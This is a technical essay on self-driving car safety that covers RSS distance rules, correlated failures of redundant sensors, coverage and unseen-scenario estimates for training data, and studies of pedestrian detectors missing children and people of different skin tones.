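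The proof works step by step through time. The car starts at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the car responds within ρ seconds and brakes until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. It therefore never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, in which software checks the logic of a proof, to the rules for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions.

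The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls from 40 metres to about 17. If the car in front is assumed to be able to stop instantly, the distance is 65 metres, and other drivers would keep cutting into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, which would at least make the trade-off between safety and traffic flow public.

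RSS also has rules for merging, junctions and pedestrians. It requires the car to be careful where its view is blocked, based on reasonable assumptions about what might be hidden there. A car following such a rule would slow down beside the parked vans without having to detect anybody.

RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause an accident, not that it won't hit anyone. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, for example, RSS allows the car to pass at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not at fault under RSS. Whether the woman in Tempe had priority under RSS would have depended on how somebody had classified that road.

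### Errors in what the rule receives

A car can apply the distance rule only to objects that its perception system detects. The rule for blocked views covers people the sensors can't see, but not a person in plain view whom the detector misses.

A distance rule can also fail because of wrong measurements. Suppose that in the example above the car in front is travelling at 10 m/s, but the perception system reports 20. The self-driving car will then treat 40 metres as sufficient, when the formula requires 59 for the true speed. In the Tempe crash, a distance rule working from Uber's wrong estimates of the woman's movement might have done little better than Uber's own software.

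A monitor can check the information before the rule uses it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor for RSS that checks for critical errors in position and speed. A monitor simpler than the main system can catch only some of that system's errors, and it needs a second source of sensor data to find an object the system missed.

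### When two channels miss the same object

If two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same object 1 time in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If one channel also misses a tenth of the objects the other misses, the joint rate is 1 in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001). Adding the second channel then reduces the miss rate by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' design has three subsystems, each based on a different technology, and treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them do. They allow for some overlap in failures by assuming that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, the majority vote misses it with probability at most 3cp². Including false alarms doubles this bound to 6cp². With c near 1, engineers could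 test each subsystem separately on about 100,000 hours of data instead of testing the whole system on a billion hours.

In the example where a tenth of failures are shared, however, c is 100, and it grows as the channels improve if the shared fraction stays the same. Suppose each subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours and any two share a tenth of their failures. The vote will fail at least once in a million hours, a thousand times more often than the target allows. Engineers would not discover this by testing the subsystems separately.

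The argument that different types of sensor fail independently is based on their physics. Radar works well in bad weather but may misread metal objects, which rarely cause problems for a camera. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar may detect objects that aren't there.

Even so, recent measurements show considerable overlap. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded whether each one found each of 187,544 objects. The table is calculated from their results.

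| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Within 10 metres, the camera detector also missed a third of the objects that the lidar detector missed, far more than the tenth in the example. These are research detectors, and a box in slightly the wrong place counted as a miss, so the miss rates are a poor guide to a robotaxi's. The overlap might also be smaller in a system that rarely misses anything, but it would have to be measured before anyone could assume that it is small.

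The measurements don't show why the misses coincide. Some objects are hard for both sensors to detect because they are small or half hidden. Shared training data could also cause coinciding misses. If the recordings contain no wheelchair users, a camera detector and a lidar detector trained on them may both fail to recognise one, even though the sensors work differently. A third network trained on the same recordings would probably fail too. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) suggests training networks specifically to make their failures coincide less often.

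Objects can also appear in the wrong place in the combined picture if a camera and a lidar shift slightly relative to each other, even when each sensor works perfectly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that such calibration faults need active monitoring, because giving more weight to one sensor than another doesn't correct them.

This leads to a disagreement about how to combine sensors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) argues for separate channels that can each drive the car alone, because a system that relies on all its sensors together may not cope when one fails. Waymo's main model combines camera, lidar and radar early on, and the company told Axios that its models had far better visibility with all three than with any of them removed. Early fusion probably misses fewer objects on an ordinary day,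 but it leaves no independent check when the fused model is wrong.

### Checkers and fallbacks

A check is useful only if the car can do something safe when the check fails. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in limited conditions with a human ready to take over, normally follows a plan based on all its sensors together. Each sensor channel also computes its own safety limit. If the car violates two or more of these limits, it switches to a safe fallback path, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Requiring two violations prevents a false alarm from one channel from making the car brake hard. Uber tried to solve the same problem with its one-second delay.

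The fallback can work without machine learning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a main perception path with several learned models that vote, and a backup path with simpler, conventional algorithms. Conventional algorithms have no training set, so they can't share the gaps in the learned models' training data. They might not identify an object as a wheelchair user, but they could still detect something solid in the lane and stop the car.

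Simple backups have their own weaknesses. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several such designs and finds that one extra model of the surroundings catches only some of the main system's errors, and that a fallback planner may have few options. A backup that can only brake would be a poor choice when a freeway lane is closed and traffic is close behind. The paper also warns that developers may build the main and backup models so closely together that they share mistakes.

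Waymo calls its validation layer independent and says it checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. But the layer itself uses AI, and Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among its main model's outputs. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss the same objects as the main model. It also can't enforce a lane closure that the system hasn't recognised. Waymo described the layer in December 2025, and its cars still drove into closed freeway lanes several times in 2026.

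### Results that would favour each design

The case for larger models would be strong if they improved on rare situations, not just on average. Researchers could remove every wheelchair user from the driving logs, train models of several sizes on the rest and test each one in simulations that include wheelchair users. If collisions with wheelchair users fell steadily as the models grew, pretraining would be filling a gap in the driving data. If only the average improved, developers would still have to find each gap themselves. Researchers could test the argument about interfaces by training two models with the same logs and computation, one on object lists and the other on raw sensor data, and checking whether the second had fewer failures.

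The best evidence on rules and checks would be a comparison of the same car with the checks on and off. Engineers could delete pedestrians from the main model's object list or falsify their speeds, then count how many collisions the checks prevented and how many needless stops they caused. They would also have to measure directly how often both channels miss the same object. Supporting a joint miss rate of 1 in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million independent objects without a joint miss, compared with about 3,000 to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each channel separately. If the measured joint rate were closer to 1 in 10,000, another sensor would not be worth adding unless its failures had different causes.

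## Whether training data can be shown to represent the road

Most arguments that a learned detector is safe depend on a claim about its data. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) sets out one such argument as a small formal proof. Engineers make every box that a network draws around a pedestrian 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, which is enough to cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data. To conclude that the enlarged boxes will also cover pedestrians on the road, they must also assume that the labels enclose the actual people and that the training data faithfully approximate the operational design domain (ODD). The argument is valid with these assumptions, but nobody can formally prove the one about the ODD.

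Engineers disagree about how far a developer can show that training data represent the road. Some believe that a developer can list what matters in the ODD and measure how much of the list the data cover. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) take this view in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* and want a measure that can realistically reach 100%. Others, including Abrecht and colleagues, argue that no list can be complete, because the variety within an ODD has no practical limit. A network's output can also change drastically after a slight change in the weather, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). A detector that passes in light rain and in heavy rain might therefore still fail at an intensity in between.

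### Describing the ODD by attributes

Developers start with a list of attributes. ISO 34503 is a standard for describing an operational design domain (ODD), and ISO 34504 supplies matching tags for scenarios. The tags can cover attributes such as weather, lighting and road type.

De Gelder and colleagues count how many recorded scenarios have each tag within each category, such as "cut-in" (a vehicle moves into the lane just ahead). With L tags, C categories and a target of n examples for each pairing of the two, the coverage is:

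coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × L × C)

N is the number of recorded scenarios with a given tag in a given category, and the sum runs over all pairings of tag and category. With a target of ten, 40 cut-ins at night and three in rain give (10 + 3) / 20 = 65%, because the 30 extra cut-ins at night don't make up for the shortage in rain.

The team tried this on highD, a dataset of drone footage covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags to describe the type, position and movement of nearby vehicles. Every tag appeared at least ten times in every category, so coverage was 100%.

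They also checked how much of the recorded driving time the ten categories described, and found it was only about 75%. In the rest, no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list, or there was no other vehicle at all. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. This second check is useful because it can reveal situations that the list left out, though only if the drones filmed them.

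A model may fail elsewhere even if its training data has full coverage. *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) found that differences between highD and NGSIM, another set of motorway recordings, cut the accuracy of lane-change prediction by up to 70%.

The result also depends on n, the required number of examples. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) measures coverage in about 120 hours of driving from each of Boston and Singapore, and the figure falls as n rises. An assessor can therefore learn very little from a reported coverage of 95% unless the developer also gives n.

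### Counting combinations

A dataset can contain many children, night scenes and running people, but no child running at night. Combinatorial testing looks for such gaps by measuring t-way coverage, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines as the share of all possible combinations of t attribute values that the tests include.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, tests pairs of attribute values (t = 2). One group of its tests has three starting positions, three distances, six kinds of pedestrian, three walking speeds, five crossing angles and three car speeds. These make 2,430 full combinations but only 216 pairs, and each test covers 15 pairs. According to the safety case, 25 tests cover every pair. But the six kinds of pedestrian and five angles alone make 30 pairs, and each test can include only one of those, so at least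 30 tests would be needed unless the engineers ruled some pairs out. An assessor could quickly find this discrepancy from the list of attributes, but not from a coverage percentage alone.

Training data that covers every pair of conditions can still miss dangerous cases, because a failure may occur only when three conditions combine. For example, the data might never include a child who runs diagonally towards a fast car.

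*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which concerns aircraft, checks whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions in the ODD before checking whether the combinations are complete. New data change the mix of combinations, so they invalidate any earlier completeness check. A carmaker that adds 5,000 scenes of snow would similarly have to recount its combinations.

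### Why rare scenes need extra weight

The simplest way to make data representative is to record ordinary driving and keep scenes in their natural proportions. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that a model learns very little about danger this way. A network learns in small steps, each based on the average correction from a batch of examples. If one scene in a million is dangerous, only about one in every thousand batches of 1,000 scenes will contain one. In the other batches, the ordinary scenes add noise without making the car safer.

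Liu and Feng calculate that removing the contribution of ordinary scenes would reduce the variance of the average correction by a factor of a million in this case. They assume that the corrections from ordinary scenes cancel out on average but are as noisy as those from dangerous ones. This strong assumption is most plausible early in training.

Developers can therefore search their fleet's logs for rare events, such as hard braking, and train the model on them more often. Liu and Feng want near misses included as well as crashes, because the model also has to learn which reactions prevent a crash.

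Oversampling rare events changes the probabilities that a model learns. If one in 1,000 pedestrians waiting at the kerb steps out in front of the car, and the developer repeats each scene of someone stepping out 100 times, the training data will contain 100 people stepping out for every 999 who wait. The trajectory predictor will learn a probability of about 9% instead of 0.1%, and the car may slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. Underestimating the probability is worse, because the car may not be ready to stop when somebody does step out.

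The developer can correct the prediction by dividing the odds by 100, which turns 100:999 back into 1:999. This works only if the factor is the same for every kind of scene. A search for hard braking finds the pedestrians the car detected. If the car tends not to detect people in dark clothes, the search will miss them, and the developer won't repeat their scenes. Dividing by 100 then makes the predicted odds of such people stepping out 100 times too low.

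Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, say that existing methods of predicting dangerous events tend to be too cautious or to miss some of those events. They propose training in stages, with dangerous events making up more of the data at each stage. Whatever the method, a developer should keep a separate set of scenes in natural proportions to check the predicted probabilities.

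### Adding simulated scenes

Simulated scenes can add rare events to a dataset, but they also have gaps. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares scenes from the CARLA simulator with Argoverse, a set of recordings from real streets. One complex pattern, in which four road users meet at a junction and one moves out of its lane, appears in 8.2% of the Argoverse scenes but only 0.3% of the CARLA scenes. CARLA has more of the simpler highway scenes.

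If a dataset has too few junctions, an engineer can simulate more. Details that nobody thought of are harder to add. For example, a simulated wheelchair user has a dog on his lap only if a programmer put it there. Such details occur on real streets without anyone planning them, which is why Abrecht and colleagues prefer recording there to using test tracks or synthetic scenes.

### How often will the next scene be new?

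According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 tells engineers to search for unknown dangerous scenarios and suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk, but sets no numerical target for it.

Simple counting can't supply one. If a developer estimates each type's probability from its share of the log, types that never appeared get a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes this as a "missing probability mass". The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, fills the gap with a very short formula:

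chance that the next scene is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of scenes in the log and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once. The formula works because, if we remove one scene from the log, its type is new to the remaining scenes only if that type appeared once. If we do this separately for every scene, f₁ of the n scenes will have a type that is new to the rest.

For example, if 500 types appear exactly once in a million logged scenes, the chance that the next scene is of an unseen type is about 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.05%. A car that meets 100 scenes an hour would then meet an unseen type about once every 20 hours. A fleet of 3,000 such cars, all driving at once, would meet one every 24 seconds.

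The true figure could be well above the estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with a standard upper limit, which adds (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n) to the estimate. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and a million scenes, this adds about 0.5 percentage points, ten times the estimate, so the car could be meeting an unseen type every two hours.

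On their data, Li and colleagues' method gives a tighter limit on the chance of encountering something new, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. Without that property, a developer who checks every week and stops testing at the first good result may just have been lucky. They also count new types of failure instead of new types of scene, which is closer to what an assessor needs to know, since many unfamiliar scenes are harmless. They tested the method on recorded sessions of AI coding assistants, not on cars, and needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. A robotaxi would need a much lower limit, and therefore much more data.

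All of these calculations assume that the scenes are independent and come from the same mix that the car will meet, or from one that differs in a known way. Driving logs routinely violate independence. A car that passes a carnival parade may record 200 scenes of people in costume in one afternoon. People in costume then don't count towards f₁, although the fleet has met them on only one occasion. Counting the types that appear on exactly one day would be more accurate.

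### What counts as a type

The Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the scenes. If the types are as broad as "pedestrian, night, rain", a log of a million scenes may contain no type that appears only once, and the estimate is then zero. If the types include each person's clothes, posture and luggage, nearly every scene in the same log is unique, and the estimate approaches 100%.

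In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 types by activity. Dividing these by the tilt of the sensor gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of recordings in types with few examples rose as the number of types grew. With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples. Merging types can only make this share smaller, so a figure from a coarse list is a lower bound.

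Pal and colleagues count thinly covered types as well as unseen ones, because a model may need more than one example to learn from. Thinly covered types can cause most of the errors even if they are a small part of the driving. If they make up 5% of encounters, and a detector is right on 80% of those and 99.9% of the rest, it is right 98.9% of the time overall, but more than nine-tenths of its errors come from the 5%.

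A reasonable rule is to split a type when the detector performs differently on part of it. If the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians but 5% of those with umbrellas, pedestrians with umbrellas should be a separate type. The critics are still partly right, because an engineer can discover such a difference only if the test data include enough pedestrians with umbrellas.

### Detectors in another country and in other weather

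*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that training data can have gaps even within a type that seems fully covered. The researchers trained a lidar-based car detector on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear weather by day, and tested it on Waymo's recordings from three American cities. They scored it by average precision, which rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms, with a maximum of 100. A detection counted only if the predicted box closely matched the true one. The table gives the results for unobstructed cars within 30 metres.

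| Detector | Score for boxes seen from above | Score for boxes in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo's data | 90.1 | 85.3 |
| Trained on KITTI | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| KITTI, corrected for average car size | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| KITTI, plus ten labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |

The detector had found most of the cars but drawn the boxes too small. Germany's best-selling car was a compact about four metres long, while America's was a pickup truck of about five metres. The lidar scans a car from only one side, so the network has to estimate the car's full size from its training data, which contained German cars. To correct this, the researchers resized the cars in the KITTI scenes to the American average and trained the detector further. They needed no labelled American scenes, only the average car size, which could be calculated from sales figures.

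These are old research detectors, and we can infer little from their scores about a robotaxi in 2026. But the experiment supports both sides of the dispute. Checking KITTI against a coverage list with the entry "cars" would have revealed no problem, because KITTI contains many cars. Once the researchers knew that car length mattered, they could measure the gap and close much of it.

Changes in weather can cause similar failures, and Abrecht and colleagues cite experiments in which they badly affected a network that estimates distances. An overall score can hide this, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) groups images by conditions such as weather, street type and time of day, and calculates each group's error rate with a margin for sampling error. If a detector fails on 4 of 200 snowy images, the rate is 2% and the formula gives an upper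 limit of about 3.9%. The formula breaks down when a group has no errors. For 20 foggy images without a failure, it gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 14%.

### Testing on streets the model has already seen

The same street can easily end up in both the training and the test set, because public driving datasets often cover a small area: 5 km² for nuScenes and 76 km² for Waymo's perception dataset, according to *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

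*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) tests models that map the road from sensor data in areas separate from those they were trained on. Average precision fell by more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. The models had partly learned to recognise locations and reproduce the maps they had seen in training.

The same problem affects end-to-end driving. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares two versions of the SparseDrive model, one trained on the usual split of nuScenes and one on a split that keeps training and test areas geographically separate. With separate areas, the average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and the average distance between the planned and recorded positions grew from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. Harder streets in the new test set might explain some of the increase, but they don't easily explain one scene from Singapore, in which the model trained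 on the usual split drew a drop-off zone before it was visible, while the other version predicted a straight road.

A robotaxi that stays in one district can benefit from having memorized its streets, and a test on those streets is then a fair measure of its ordinary driving. That test doesn't measure how the robotaxi will drive after the city rebuilds a junction or the company expands to a new district, so a developer should report scores on both familiar and unfamiliar streets.

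Repeated use can also make a test set less reliable, because developers keep the changes that happen to raise the score. Abrecht and colleagues recommend a held-out set that developers never see.

### Wrong and missing labels

Even a dataset with the right scenes can mislead if its labels are wrong. Abrecht and colleagues cite a tool that found labelling errors in both public and private datasets, and they warn that such errors can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

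Missing labels are especially misleading because people and detectors tend to overlook the same pedestrians. Suppose 10,000 pedestrians appear in the test images and the detector misses 100 of them, or 1%. The people labelling the images overlook 200, including 60 of those the detector missed. The test then shows 40 misses among 9,800 labelled pedestrians, or about 0.4%. The 140 unlabelled pedestrians that the detector did find count as false alarms, and an engineer who retrains the detector to remove these false alarms will teach it to ignore real people.

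### What an assessor could ask for

An assessor should start by asking the developer for a table that gives, for each combination of attributes, the number of independent encounters in the training and test data, the error rate and its upper limit, and a reason for every empty cell. The table can also show whether a detector misses some groups of people more often than others. The developer should fix the list of attributes before collecting the data, or at least record every later change, so that nobody can make the coverage look better by deleting a row.

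The assessor could then test the Good–Turing estimate by having the cars record another 100,000 scenes on ordinary drives after the developer has finished the dataset. If the estimate of 0.05% is right, about 50 of these scenes should belong to types missing from the original log. If 400 do, either the estimate was wrong or the original log came from a different mix of roads. The assessor can run this test without access to the model, and a developer can't pass it by choosing convenient scenes. A developer could still pass by using very broad types, so the assessor should have part of the sample sorted again by a finer list.

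To check the labels, a second team could label a few thousand images without seeing the first team's work. They should concentrate on places where lidar recorded something upright but the image has no label, since an unlabelled pedestrian is most likely to be there.

The assessor should also bring a list of scenes the developer hasn't seen. It could include flooded roads and construction zones, where cars have already failed, and odder scenes, such as a man pushing a wardrobe on a trolley. The developer would have to say how many similar scenes are in the training data, then run the detector on new examples from streets it has never seen. If the detector fails on several scenes that the developer's table marks as covered, the types in that table are too broad.

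## Whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often

Several research teams have tested whether pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often by labelling people in street photographs by age, gender or skin tone and counting how many in each group a detector missed. These studies consistently show that detectors miss children more often than adults. Their results on skin tone conflict, and one widely reported difference shrank to almost nothing in the revised paper.

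### How a detector becomes worse at finding some people

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, distinguish two ways a shortage of training examples can do harm. Their training photographs contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned pedestrians. The network has less variety to learn from in the smaller group, so it will probably make more errors on new people from that group. Training also gives every person equal weight, so the larger group can influence the network up to 3.5 times as strongly. Adding pictures of the smaller group would help with both problems, but weighting its existing pictures more heavily would help only with the second.

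Some people are harder to detect because they take up fewer pixels. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera, so a 1.1-metre child at 20 metres appears the same height as a 1.75-metre adult at 32 metres. Poor contrast, such as a dark coat against an unlit wall, also gives the detector less information.

Labels can hide the problem, because the people who draw them may overlook the same small children as the detector.

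An average can also hide a difference between groups. In one test, a detector called Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of 19,524 adults and 26.1% of 591 children, but its overall miss rate was only 5.9%.

Researchers usually report the difference between two groups' miss rates:

gap = (missed in group A / everyone in group A) − (missed in group B / everyone in group B)

Faster R-CNN misses children five times as often as adults, a difference of 20.8 percentage points in miss rate.

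Both figures depend on what counts as a detection. Testers measure the overlap between the predicted box and the labelled box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If the boxes are the same height and a predicted box 60 pixels wide contains a labelled box 40 pixels wide, the overlap is 40/60, or 67%. That counts as a detection under the usual minimum of 50% but as a miss under a strict minimum of 75%.

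### Skin tone in one American dataset

Wilson and colleagues used BDD100K, a set of driving photographs from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in the sun. They could not label small figures reliably, so they kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

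They then tested eight versions of two common detectors and scored them by average precision, the measure used in the experiment with German and American cars. The table gives the average scores.

| Required overlap | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |
| Average over limits from 50% to 95% | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 |

The detectors did almost equally well on both groups under the loose limit, so most of the difference came from how accurately they drew the boxes. This is less alarming than overlooking darker-skinned people altogether, but inaccurate boxes can still be dangerous. If a box were 20% too short, a system that estimates distance from box height would judge a pedestrian 20 metres away to be 25 metres away.

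The gap was still 4.8 points when Wilson and colleagues left out partly hidden people, so their presence did not explain it. Darkness didn't seem to explain it either. The researchers tested only one detector separately by time of day, and at night it did better on darker-skinned people, although the night photographs included only 15 of them.

The main criticism of the study is its small sample, which Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate that a detector's score for the darker-skinned group could be wrong by 17 points. Confirming a five-point gap would require about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They reply that the gap appeared with many models and training settings, and in the larger training set. The agreement between models is weak support, because something unusual about the 100 people could affect all eight detectors tested on them. The result on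 the larger set is more useful for detectors that were trained on other photographs.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) later also criticized the study, in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, for using only one dataset. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) argued in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* that a small set of real photographs isn't enough to separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of other differences between the scenes.

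### Children in four datasets

Brandao also tested detectors for bias in 2019, using photographs labelled by age and gender. All 24 methods missed children more often than adults, while the differences between men and women were not statistically significant. Pathiraja and colleagues describe these as classical detectors, such as support vector machines, so the result did not show whether deep learning would do better.

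Li and colleagues tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 photographs from four datasets, three European and one American. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian's age and gender, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, and counted a detection only if its box overlapped the labelled box by at least 50%. The first four detectors in the table recognise many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The skin-tone columns cover only the BDD100K dataset.

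| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Lighter skin missed | Darker skin missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
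| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20.14 points. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual model or city.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, because both children and the pedestrians that the detectors missed tended to have smaller bounding boxes. This is plausible, but comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would test it better, since the gap should disappear if size explains all of it. If part of the gap remained, the detectors might also be worse at recognising children's proportions or movements, perhaps because they had learned mostly from adults.

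Low contrast doesn't explain the gap between children and adults well. The gap was 18.3 points in the photographs with the lowest contrast, 21.1 in the middle group and 18.1 in those with the highest. At night, the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults, compared with 41% and 19% by day. The gap was three points wider at night, but the night photographs contained only about 70 children, so this increase could easily be chance.

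Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children in the test data had distorted their result. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, and the gap remained. This shows that their estimate for adults was stable, but it adds no information about the children. It also doesn't show whether the detectors would have done better with more children in their training data.

### The skin-tone result that changed

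The first version of the Li paper, also from 2023, had a title beginning "Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street" and reported gaps of 19.67 points for children and 7.52 points for darker-skinned people. IoT World Today covered the study in *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* and noted that it had not yet been peer reviewed. In the second version, the gap for children was 20.14 points, and the detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often than darker-skinned people, by 0.44 points.

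New photographs probably didn't cause the change, because both versions report the same number of images and the same 3,513 skin-tone labels. The first version reported particular problems with two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. The average daytime miss rate for darker-skinned people fell from 35.2% in that version to 27.2% in the revision. The average for lighter-skinned people hardly changed, and neither did the results for MGAN and PRNet. If the whole change came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, their miss rates for darker-skinned people must have fallen by about 32 points on average.

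The most likely reason is therefore a correction to the results for those two detectors, perhaps to fix a mistake in matching boxes to labels, although this is an inference from the numbers. The revision's introduction still claims significant bias by skin tone, but two sentences later it gives the gap as only 0.44 points.

The journal version of Li, Chen and colleagues' *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025) keeps the figure of 20.14 points for children, but its abstract no longer mentions a skin-tone gap and instead highlights gender differences at night. In the second version's results, the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men at night, with almost no difference by day.

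In 2024, Pathiraja and colleagues still cited the first version as evidence that older detectors were more likely to miss darker-skinned people.

The revised result is closer to that of Wilson and colleagues than it first appears. Li and colleagues used existing skin-tone labels for BDD100K, and their totals of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people exactly match Wilson's training set. Both studies found an average difference of less than one point when they required a 50% overlap. Wilson's larger gaps came from stricter overlap requirements, which Li and colleagues did not use in this comparison.

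The average in the revision combines eight models whose results differed. The four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, while three of the four specialised ones missed darker-skinned people more often. An assessor can therefore learn little from the average about the particular model in a car.

### A transformer detector, body size and clothing

Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR using FACET, a collection of 32,000 photographs annotated for skin tone on a ten-step scale. DETR is a detector based on the transformer, a type of network that can relate every part of an image to every other part.

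On the full set of photographs, DETR detected lighter-skinned people more reliably. But when the researchers kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR did better on darker-skinned people by most measures. The mix of people in a photograph evidently affected the result, so the choice of photographs may explain part of a measured gap. For example, one group might appear more often in crowds, where detection is harder.

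They then used the CARLA simulator to control more of the scene. They filled a virtual town with one type of pedestrian at a time and repeated the drive in five densities of fog. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but DETR was worse at detecting small bodies (children). The test used only one virtual figure for each skin tone, so it is weak evidence that skin tone doesn't matter.

Most of CARLA's pedestrians are fully clothed, with only the face and hands exposed. When the researchers examined which parts of the image DETR used, it appeared to rely on the whole body. Clothing might therefore matter more than skin, and the researchers suggest that raincoats and umbrellas could also affect detection. They did not test this, partly because the simulator had only 50 pedestrian models, which were hard to customise. A useful test would show the same figure in a dark coat, a bright coat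 and a long robe, at the same distance and in the same light.

### How many wheelchair users would a test need?

Li and colleagues left out disability because they thought it was hard to identify consistently in pictures from a car. That is true of deafness, but most wheelchairs are easy to see. It is harder to find enough wheelchair users to measure how often detectors miss them.

Say a detector misses 10% of 2,000 adults on foot and 15% of 100 wheelchair users. The gap is five points. The usual approximate 95% interval for a gap between two independent groups is:

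gap ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. In this example, the margin is:

1.96 × √( 0.15 × 0.85/100 + 0.10 × 0.90/2,000 ) ≈ 0.071

The interval therefore runs from about −2 to 12 points. The detector might be slightly better at finding wheelchair users than other adults, or it might miss them more than twice as often. A developer could correctly report "no significant difference", but the result would not show that the detector worked equally well for both groups.

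Even with 20,000 adults on foot, the margin would still be about seven points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 wheelchair users. If the miss rates stayed the same, about 210 wheelchair users would be just enough for the interval to exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the developer would need about 470 different wheelchair users in different places, rather than 470 frames of a few volunteers.

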